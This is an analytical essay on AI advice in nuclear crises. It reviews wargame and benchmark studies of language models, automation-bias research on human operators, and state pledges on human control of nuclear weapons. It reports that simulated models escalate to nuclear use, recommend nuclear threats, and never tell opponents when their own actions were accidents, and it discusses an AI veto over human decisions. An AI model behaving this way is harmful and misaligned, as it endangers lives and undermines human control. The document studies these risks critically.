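
The forum post's main complaint is about the accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. They happened 46 times, and the published totals include their effects. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and an accident turned it into an all-out attack. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

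Part of the confusion began with a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Its headline is about signalling, but it also quotes Payne saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Both statements are in the paper, because both sides also signalled in 20 of the 21 games. Singer quotes a *New York Post* headline that described the models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and says it was accurate, but the experiment cannot support that comparison because no humans played.

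### Asking for advice instead

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a setting closer to that of an adviser, who only has to recommend something, whereas a model that plays a leader has a role, an opponent and a way to win. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model advised and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

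In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There were no correct answers. The researchers measured how often each model chose each option and whether it gave the same answer when they asked again.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
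|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Less than 0.01% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |

A model that picked at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40 percent of the time, and every model tested chose them much less often. Nuclear threats were still fairly common. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats this readily could make them seem more normal.

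The country being advised affected the results more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. This difference may not be a fault, since Pakistan's real strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and an adviser that ignored this would give bad advice. It would be more worrying if an American planner used the same models to predict what North Korea would do, because an exaggerated estimate could make a first strike look necessary.

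Some versions of the prompts added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. When the prompts mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

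The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than which way they lean on average. For 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the software supplied it, then show colleagues only that answer. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

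A model's leaning in one area is also a poor guide to its leaning in another. Claude's recommendations in a crisis were among the least forceful, but it advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

The options offered influenced the answers. One was restrained and four were forceful, a mix the researchers defend as reflecting real nuclear doctrine. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time. The models often combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, they rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

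### How much of this is the model?

GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments. In Payne's games, it crossed the 450 threshold in every game with a deadline. As an adviser, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. The first figure counts whole games and includes some threats, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The setting in which a model is tested can therefore affect the result more than which model is tested.

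Payne's setting encouraged escalation. His scoring rewarded the more extreme action and counted territory and military losses, but not dead civilians. In the first-strike scenario, he told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that took such action was following its instructions. His description of Gemini as a "madman" has a similar problem, because the brief for one of the two leaders already described him as unpredictable. According to its footnote, one remark that Payne quotes as an example of Gemini's use of unpredictability comes from a game that Claude played against itself.

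Payne answers that every model played both leaders and that their styles remained distinct. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but weaker evidence of how aggressive any of them would be in a real crisis, where a leader could not expect to win by using nuclear weapons.

Other simulations suggest that his rules do not fully explain the results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI games in which nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, well before its survival was in doubt. The strikes were usually limited. Exercises with human players had pointed to the same threshold.

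Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put people through the same scenarios as the models, so their studies don't show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise. Officials can favour escalation too. Some of those in the earlier survey were likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran, but that scenario was too different for a direct comparison with the models.

The results also go out of date quickly. Newer models have superseded all three that Payne tested, and at least the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Zhipu and Alibaba models in the benchmark. Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 the latest Sonnet model, but Sonnet 4.5 had come out months before he published. A military would also add its own instructions, documents and tools to a model, so it would need to test the complete system.

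### Are researchers worrying about the wrong thing?

Singer argues that research on AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention and money away from more likely dangers. He thinks no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. He also sees little military need for AI to launch nuclear weapons, because armies want AI to find small, moving targets quickly, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

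He is more worried about three other effects of AI:

- An arms race could become more intense because governments fear that whoever falls behind in AI will never catch up.
- Leaders could misjudge a crisis because of fake images, faulty software or wrong guesses about a rival's AI, which is harder to count than ships or missiles.
- AI-assisted guidance helps some hypersonic weapons steer around sensors, so leaders learn of an attack later and have less time to respond.

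He would put more effort into controlling such weapons, improving defences and teaching leaders what AI can do.

Singer is probably right that no leader will soon hand the launch decision to a language model, and Payne agrees that nobody is proposing it. But the Chinese procurement study is weak support for this claim, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. Singer lists many organisations that have funded work on AI and nuclear weapons, but he does not show that this money would otherwise have gone to the problems he prefers.

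Singer's argument is least convincing about advice. Software can influence even a leader who never defers to it. In the briefing-slide example, the president relies entirely on his or her own judgement and still never sees the option to wait. Singer's own list of the causes of misjudgement includes algorithmic bias, so biased advice from software is one of the dangers he wants people to take more seriously.

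### Could software give calmer advice?

Software could plausibly give better advice than people do. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions, which could reduce miscalculation. Software does not get tired or want revenge after an attack. It also has no career to protect, so it could give a president information that an ambitious adviser would leave out.

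Software could also be more reliable than human advisers about offering restraint as an option. Engineers could build in Weiner's rule about listing the option not to launch. Human advisers could follow it too, but under pressure they might forget or decide that it wasted the president's time. The software could also check how much its recommendation depended on the wording of the question by trying several versions before anyone saw an answer.

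The forum post goes further and suggests an AI that could veto a human decision to escalate but could never start or escalate a conflict itself. This would limit the harm from a model biased towards force. But an adversary would have a strong reason to attack or deceive such a system, since a false veto could block retaliation. A system that could only object would keep much of the benefit with less of that risk.

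Software may not be free of emotion. Language models learn from what people write, and Payne cites research suggesting they can pick up emotional biases from it. GPT-5.2's last-minute escalation looks like the gamble that prospect theory predicts from people who face a certain loss. It may instead have been sound play, because a side about to lose everything under the rules had nothing left to lose by gambling. The games cannot show which explanation is right.

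Software that lacks anger may also lack fear, which has helped to hold leaders back. In Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* (2026), Zhao raises a deeper problem, that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". An adviser can give good advice without feeling dread, but only if it gives enough weight to what a nuclear war would destroy. If it feels no dread, that weight has to come from its training, and the briefing-slide example shows how easily designers could get it wrong.

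The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a calm adviser could also fail by mistaking an unauthorised act for a government decision. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's 2018 argument that an AI built on the rational-actor model might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided, and they point to Johnson's related discussion in *AI and the Bomb*. Like the game theory described earlier, this model treats a state as a single player, so it accounts poorly for events that nobody in the government chose. If the submarine B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, such a system could have read an exhausted captain's mistake as Moscow's decision to start a nuclear war, and recommended a matching response.

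Payne's own games offer some support for this. The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, and no model told its opponent when one of its own actions had been an accident. People also mistake accidents for aggression, and the games' rules gave the models no direct way to recognise the other side's accidents. Still, a calm adviser could be as dangerous as an angry one if it overlooks the possibility of an accident.

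Engineers could guard against this by making the software list "accident or unauthorised act" beside any hostile explanation. They could also give the software and experienced officers the same ambiguous incidents, including some that were accidents, and compare how often each recommended force. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to respond to their scenarios, which would provide the human comparison that both studies lack.

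## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, and have found that people can trust a machine too much or too little.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alert came (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a driver who died in 2016 when his Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film. Algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement.

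A single mistake doesn't prove either bias. Someone who relies on a program that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally make an error by following it, but may still have been sensible to rely on it. To show bias, researchers need to find that people trust the machine too much or too little, given how often it is right.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down with guided missiles. Both can fire without human input while a person supervises. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people.

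Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace these errors largely to how the Army had taught crews to use the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews would have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person gave the confirmation it required to engage. One researcher they quote concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

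In the Navy, several sailors worked on identifying each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. On 3 July 1988, three years before that manual, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed.

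The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a crew working with conflicting information, though accounts of automation often present this as a crew rejecting a correct computer. Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian transponder code, but an operator had also linked the airliner to a military code from a plane on the ground at the same airfield. The officer in charge of air defence accepted the military code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both civilian and military codes. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no flight because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable crossed a time zone. The captain then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

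The Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct readings. In both cases, the crews expected an attack and fired at people who were not attacking them. Teaching crews to be more sceptical of computers might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to question their own fear of an attack.

### An experiment with future officers

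Accidents show that these errors happen but not how common they are. To measure this, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a simplified version of an air-defence crew's job. Each cadet judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tails. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

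The cadets first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing it. The researchers randomly decided whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an identical 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). From that sample, they selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for bias only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

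| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures come from a statistical model of 870 trials, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong. They are more useful for judging a safeguard because they estimate how often people give in to bad advice. By either measure, the cadets gave in about half as often as the public.

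The last row of the table suggests that people rejected correct advice very often, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone whose first answer was right had no reason to switch when the AI agreed, and so would seem to count as averse.

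The number of trials supports this reading. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues counted 516. They would have counted far fewer if they had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The advice should have been correct in about half of the 516 trials, or 258. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of those trials and disagreed in about 59. Of the 258 trials, 229 count as rejections, and the cadets switched in the other 29. They would then have rejected correct advice they actually disagreed with in about 30 trials, which is half of the disagreements but only 6 percent of all 516 trials.

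This estimate depends on practice scores, which may be a poor guide to the timed rounds. The same calculation for the public implies that people gave in to wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is hard to believe. Even so, the published 45 percent is almost certainly far too high as a measure of aversion. It also can't support the paper's other conclusion, that West Point's training leaves aversion unchanged.

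The finding on automation bias is more reliable. People whose first answer matched the AI's wrong advice also had no reason to change it, so they counted as having resisted the advice. The public probably gave such wrong first answers more often than the cadets did, so a corrected comparison would probably favour the cadets even more.

### What made the cadets different?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less likely to think it more accurate than humans. But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

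The cadets were also better at the task. The researchers adjusted for practice scores too, but five practice rounds are an imprecise measure of skill, and people who are sure of what they saw have less reason to take advice. Across all the rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers about 6 percent of the time and the public 11 or 12 percent, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The cadets may therefore have been harder to persuade in general, which would protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice.

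Other differences between the groups make it harder to credit the training. The surveys took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The cadets all attended an American academy and were 72 percent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

The cadets responded much more than the public did to being told how thoroughly a source had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they heard that the source was extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they heard that it was still in testing. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" source was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-placed confidence, and it was sensible given what they had heard. But an official who assures officers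 that a system has passed its tests could make them nearly twice as likely to defer to it, whether or not the tests were any good.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice anything the AI had failed to report. It may also underestimate errors of commission, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a warning officer often sees the software's assessment first.

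### A test modelled on Petrov

An undergraduate researcher designed an experiment closer to Petrov's situation in 1983, in which a computer reports an attack but other evidence points against it. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

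Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI with access to the same 25 indicators. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What participants had seen before | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
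| An AI that had been badly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

These percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean 3, 11 and 4 people launched. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra people in one group. Most participants had no relevant expertise and might have deferred to any confident adviser. No group received the same advice from a human expert, which would have helped test this.

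The third group's result is encouraging because it suggests that a single failure in training can stop people from deferring blindly. But an AI that has failed once in four crises deserves much less trust, and these participants may have become dismissive of it rather than more careful. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

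Also unlike Petrov, who could only report, the participants could order a first strike. They had about four seconds per indicator, which may have pushed them towards the AI's summary. Even so, more than two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI did not follow its recommendation to strike.

The researcher ran the same test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now very old, but the result is a reason to have a second AI make its own assessment before it sees the verdict it is checking.

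### Do soldiers distrust AI?

Research on serving soldiers has found more distrust of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

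These experiments compared trust in AI with trust in people, but did not test whether that trust matched accuracy. If the AI's targets were no better than the officers', preferring the officers was not a mistake, and hesitating over a strike that would kill many civilians may be good judgement. A preference for human advice also does not show that people scrutinise the AI enough, since they could be approving too many strikes from both the AI and the officers.

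The results also seem to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza. A passage from the study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), cites reports that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators were following policy rather than showing a bias. That affects the remedy, because training individuals to be sceptical does little good if they are under orders to act anyway, as the duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) was in June 1980.

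In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated how much they would trust nine imaginary AI systems that differed in features such as accuracy, autonomy, purpose and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for systems that put the most civilians at risk.

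Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. The survey supports this as a description of their opinions, but people who sincerely believe that humans should stay in control may still accept whatever a screen shows when they are on duty. The survey also asked about new Army technology in a large war, so it is only indirect evidence about the strategic decisions in the paper's title. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system without a human to hold accountable. That standard would be far too low for nuclear warning, because real attacks are so rare that nearly all the alarms from a system that met it could still be false.

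AI advice may matter less when people can see the answer for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked participants to decide whether to shoot or hold fire in simulated battlefield scenes. In some scenes, software labelled the people and objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in straightforward situations where participants felt sure of what they saw. By contrast, a leader who receives a missile warning has nothing to look at except what sensors and software have produced.

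### Why a better machine may get less checking

Improving the software should leave people fewer mistakes to catch, but it can also make them worse at catching the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The number of mistakes that get through depends on both the machine and the person:

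Mistakes that get through = how often the machine is wrong × how often the person fails to notice

If an old system is wrong once in 100 reports and officers miss 10 percent of its errors, one error gets through in every 1,000 reports. If a new system is wrong only once in 1,000 reports, but officers have come to trust it and miss 80 percent of its errors, one gets through in every 1,250 reports. The new system makes 90 percent fewer errors, but only 20 percent fewer get through. A planner who assumed that officers would still miss only 10 percent would expect one undetected error in every 10,000 reports.

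It is often reasonable to check a system less when its errors are rare and do little harm. If a check takes a minute and an error wastes an hour, checking every report from a system that errs once in 1,000 times takes about 1,000 minutes for each hour saved. The same habit is disastrous when an error could start a nuclear war. Officers learn how rare errors are from their daily work, but they can't learn from it how much harm the worst error would do.

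A warning system's good record could therefore be dangerous. Petrov was wary of his satellites partly because they were new. After ten years without a false alarm, he would have had less reason to doubt them.

People also lose skills they don't use. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots fewer chances to practise taking over in difficult situations, which may make them worse at it. Experience doesn't reliably prevent dependence on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to make errors of omission.

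Warning officers get practice by dismissing ambiguous detections. Software that screened out most of these events would save a great deal of time, but officers would then have dismissed few false warnings before facing one that the software missed.

### When do people and software make a good team?

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software so that each checks or complements the other. Lushenko cites research in which the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone.

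Suppose, for example, that a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, an officer does so 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 2 percent. They disagree on the other 26 percent, with the program right on 18 percent of all questions and the officer right on 8 percent. The team's accuracy is 90 percent if the officer always defers to the program and 80 percent if the officer always overrules it. To improve on the program alone, the officer must choose the right answer in more than 69 percent of the disagreements.

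Sometimes it is safer for the person not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that pilots of the Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely.

The Navy knows this because its pilots have launched from carriers many times. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear attacks to show whether the software or the officer is more likely to be right. The best reason to keep the officer is that the officer may have information the software lacks, such as that a test is under way. An officer who has only the software's output can add little beyond a general willingness to doubt it.

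### Training and displays that help

The experiment modelled on Petrov suggests that showing trainees realistic failures is one of the more promising remedies. Instructors would need to mix these failures with true warnings that look doubtful, and score trainees on both, to avoid teaching simple distrust. They would also need to vary the faults, because an officer who has seen only the famous wrong-tape and bad-chip alarms may learn to recognise little else.

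It would also help to have officers record their own assessment before they see the software's. Kahn and colleagues used this step in their experiment to measure switching, but it could also serve as a safeguard, because it preserves an independent opinion and lets a supervisor see disagreements. An officer assessing a sensor report in peacetime may be able to spare thirty seconds for this, but that is a lot to ask of someone who has to report on a possible attack within minutes.

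The evidence on whether explanations help people judge an AI's recommendations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, fuller information closed the gap between trust in the AI and trust in human officers, and the researchers say it made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were easier to explain, although people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review warning that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

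The same review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This is another reason for missile-warning systems to show the separate sensor results beside the software's conclusion, rather than a written explanation. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that "passive monitoring is insufficient" and propose points at which a person must review the system's output before a crisis can escalate further. They don't test the idea, and a compulsory review can become a formality. SAC's new rule after June 1980 is a better model, because it specified exactly what the duty officer had to compare.

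More time makes it easier for people to check a machine's output, but they don't always do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount how the UK Post Office's reliance on a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Managers did not face a seven-minute deadline, and they had plenty of evidence that the system was wrong, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing.

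### Would a president and advisers do better?

None of these experiments reproduces a presidential decision. The cadets judged ten aircraft each, with a picture in front of them and little at stake. A president would judge one warning with no picture to check it against, and could not take back a launch. Most of the remedies also depend on repetition, which suits warning officers but not presidents.

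The captain of the Vincennes is a closer comparison because he had to make one irreversible decision in a few minutes, relying on what his officers told him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed". The investigation faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain, who received the mistake as a report from a trusted colleague.

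This weakens the most hopeful argument from the Israeli experiments, that people become more wary of AI as the stakes rise. Those participants knew which recommendations came from a machine. A president would probably hear a general say that the country was under attack, and might not know that software had produced the assessment, in which case a distrust of algorithms would not help.

Even when leaders know that AI is involved, distrust of the software would help if it wrongly reported an attack, but would be dangerous if it correctly identified a false alarm and frightened advisers refused to believe it. The Vincennes crew made a similar error when they overlooked data showing that the aircraft was climbing away.

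*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups of analysts, former military advisers and technologists worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. They trusted the AI when it agreed with their views and dismissed it when it did not. One participant said that "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained that nobody knew what it was optimising for. If leaders behave in the same way, software will do least to correct them when they are already convinced that an attack is coming.

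Advisers could correct each other, but the workshop's participants thought that hierarchy often silences dissent and that outcomes depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data. Six advisers who have read the same screen also share only one source of information. The workshop had no control group, and every group went through the same three rounds in the same order, so its findings are only observations. In the last round, the software flagged points where bias might enter the discussion, but any improvement could have come from the warnings or from having already played the crisis twice.

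Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders will defer even more to language models because the models' answers read like careful human thought. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. A missile-tracking program gives a label and a score, which prompt people to ask about error rates. A fluent page of analysis feels more like advice from a colleague, and people facing a terrible decision may welcome advice that seems certain.

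Leaders are least likely to catch errors of omission. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The commander can question whether that building is a good target, but isn't shown the alternatives the software left out. A president has the same difficulty when shown three options on a slide, or when told about a warning but not about the sensor that failed to confirm it.

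The warning officers are better placed to catch both kinds of error, because they can practise, see the sensor data and ask another site what it has detected. They stopped the false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Software that skips these officers to give the president more time would therefore remove the people most likely to notice that a warning was false.

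## What have states promised, and what would make human control effective?

Warning officers can stop a false alarm only if their government keeps them in the process and gives them information they can check. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. None of these statements is a treaty, and most cover the decision to launch but not the information used to make it.

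### The pledges

Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. Several governments made their statements at review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| State | Promise | Force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (June 2022) | National strategy | Warning, analysis and planning |
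| United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) | Joint NPT working paper | Which actions are critical |
| United States, China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024) | Statement by two leaders | Everything before and after the decision |
| United States | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions (2024) | Statement of policy in a law | What the president hears before deciding |
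| China | "All relevant weapons systems" under human control (November 2025) | White paper | Software that only informs or advises |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | Diplomatic statement | Warning, analysis and planning |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) | National NPT report | How much software may do |
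| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | National NPT report | How much of the informing a person must do |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Submission to the UN | What counts as meaningful |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear public position | None | Everything |

The 2022 joint text goes furthest because it covers informing a decision as well as carrying it out, as does the American Nuclear Posture Review of that year. The American report of May 2026 keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation, and the change may only have been meant to shorten the sentence. Read strictly, though, the 2022 wording required a person at every critical step, while the new wording could be satisfied by a single person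 somewhere in the process.

American law is weaker than American policy. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 bill that would have banned using government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. In 2024, Congress enacted only a statement of policy, which sets a goal for officials but does not cut off money if they depart from it.

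In December 2024 Russia called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint, but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That month the commander of its missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

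GZERO Media (2024) reported that about 60 of the 100 countries at a September 2024 summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that repeats the 2022 wording. Pakistan and the three Western nuclear states endorsed it, but China did not. The United States had wanted a similar sentence in its own 2023 declaration on military AI but, according to Su and colleagues, left it out after officials from states without nuclear weapons raised doubts. Some feared that a rule about human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

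### The vote at the United Nations

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This covers warning and analysis as well as the launch decision. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, but it is not legally binding.

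The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan said the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences between countries.

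The Western objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, but it doesn't justify a vote against. A government can believe that AI improves missile warning and still accept human oversight of it, and the three had already promised something close to this in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

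Governments disagree more about AI in nuclear command than about military AI in general. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, compared with 115 to 8 for the draft on nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

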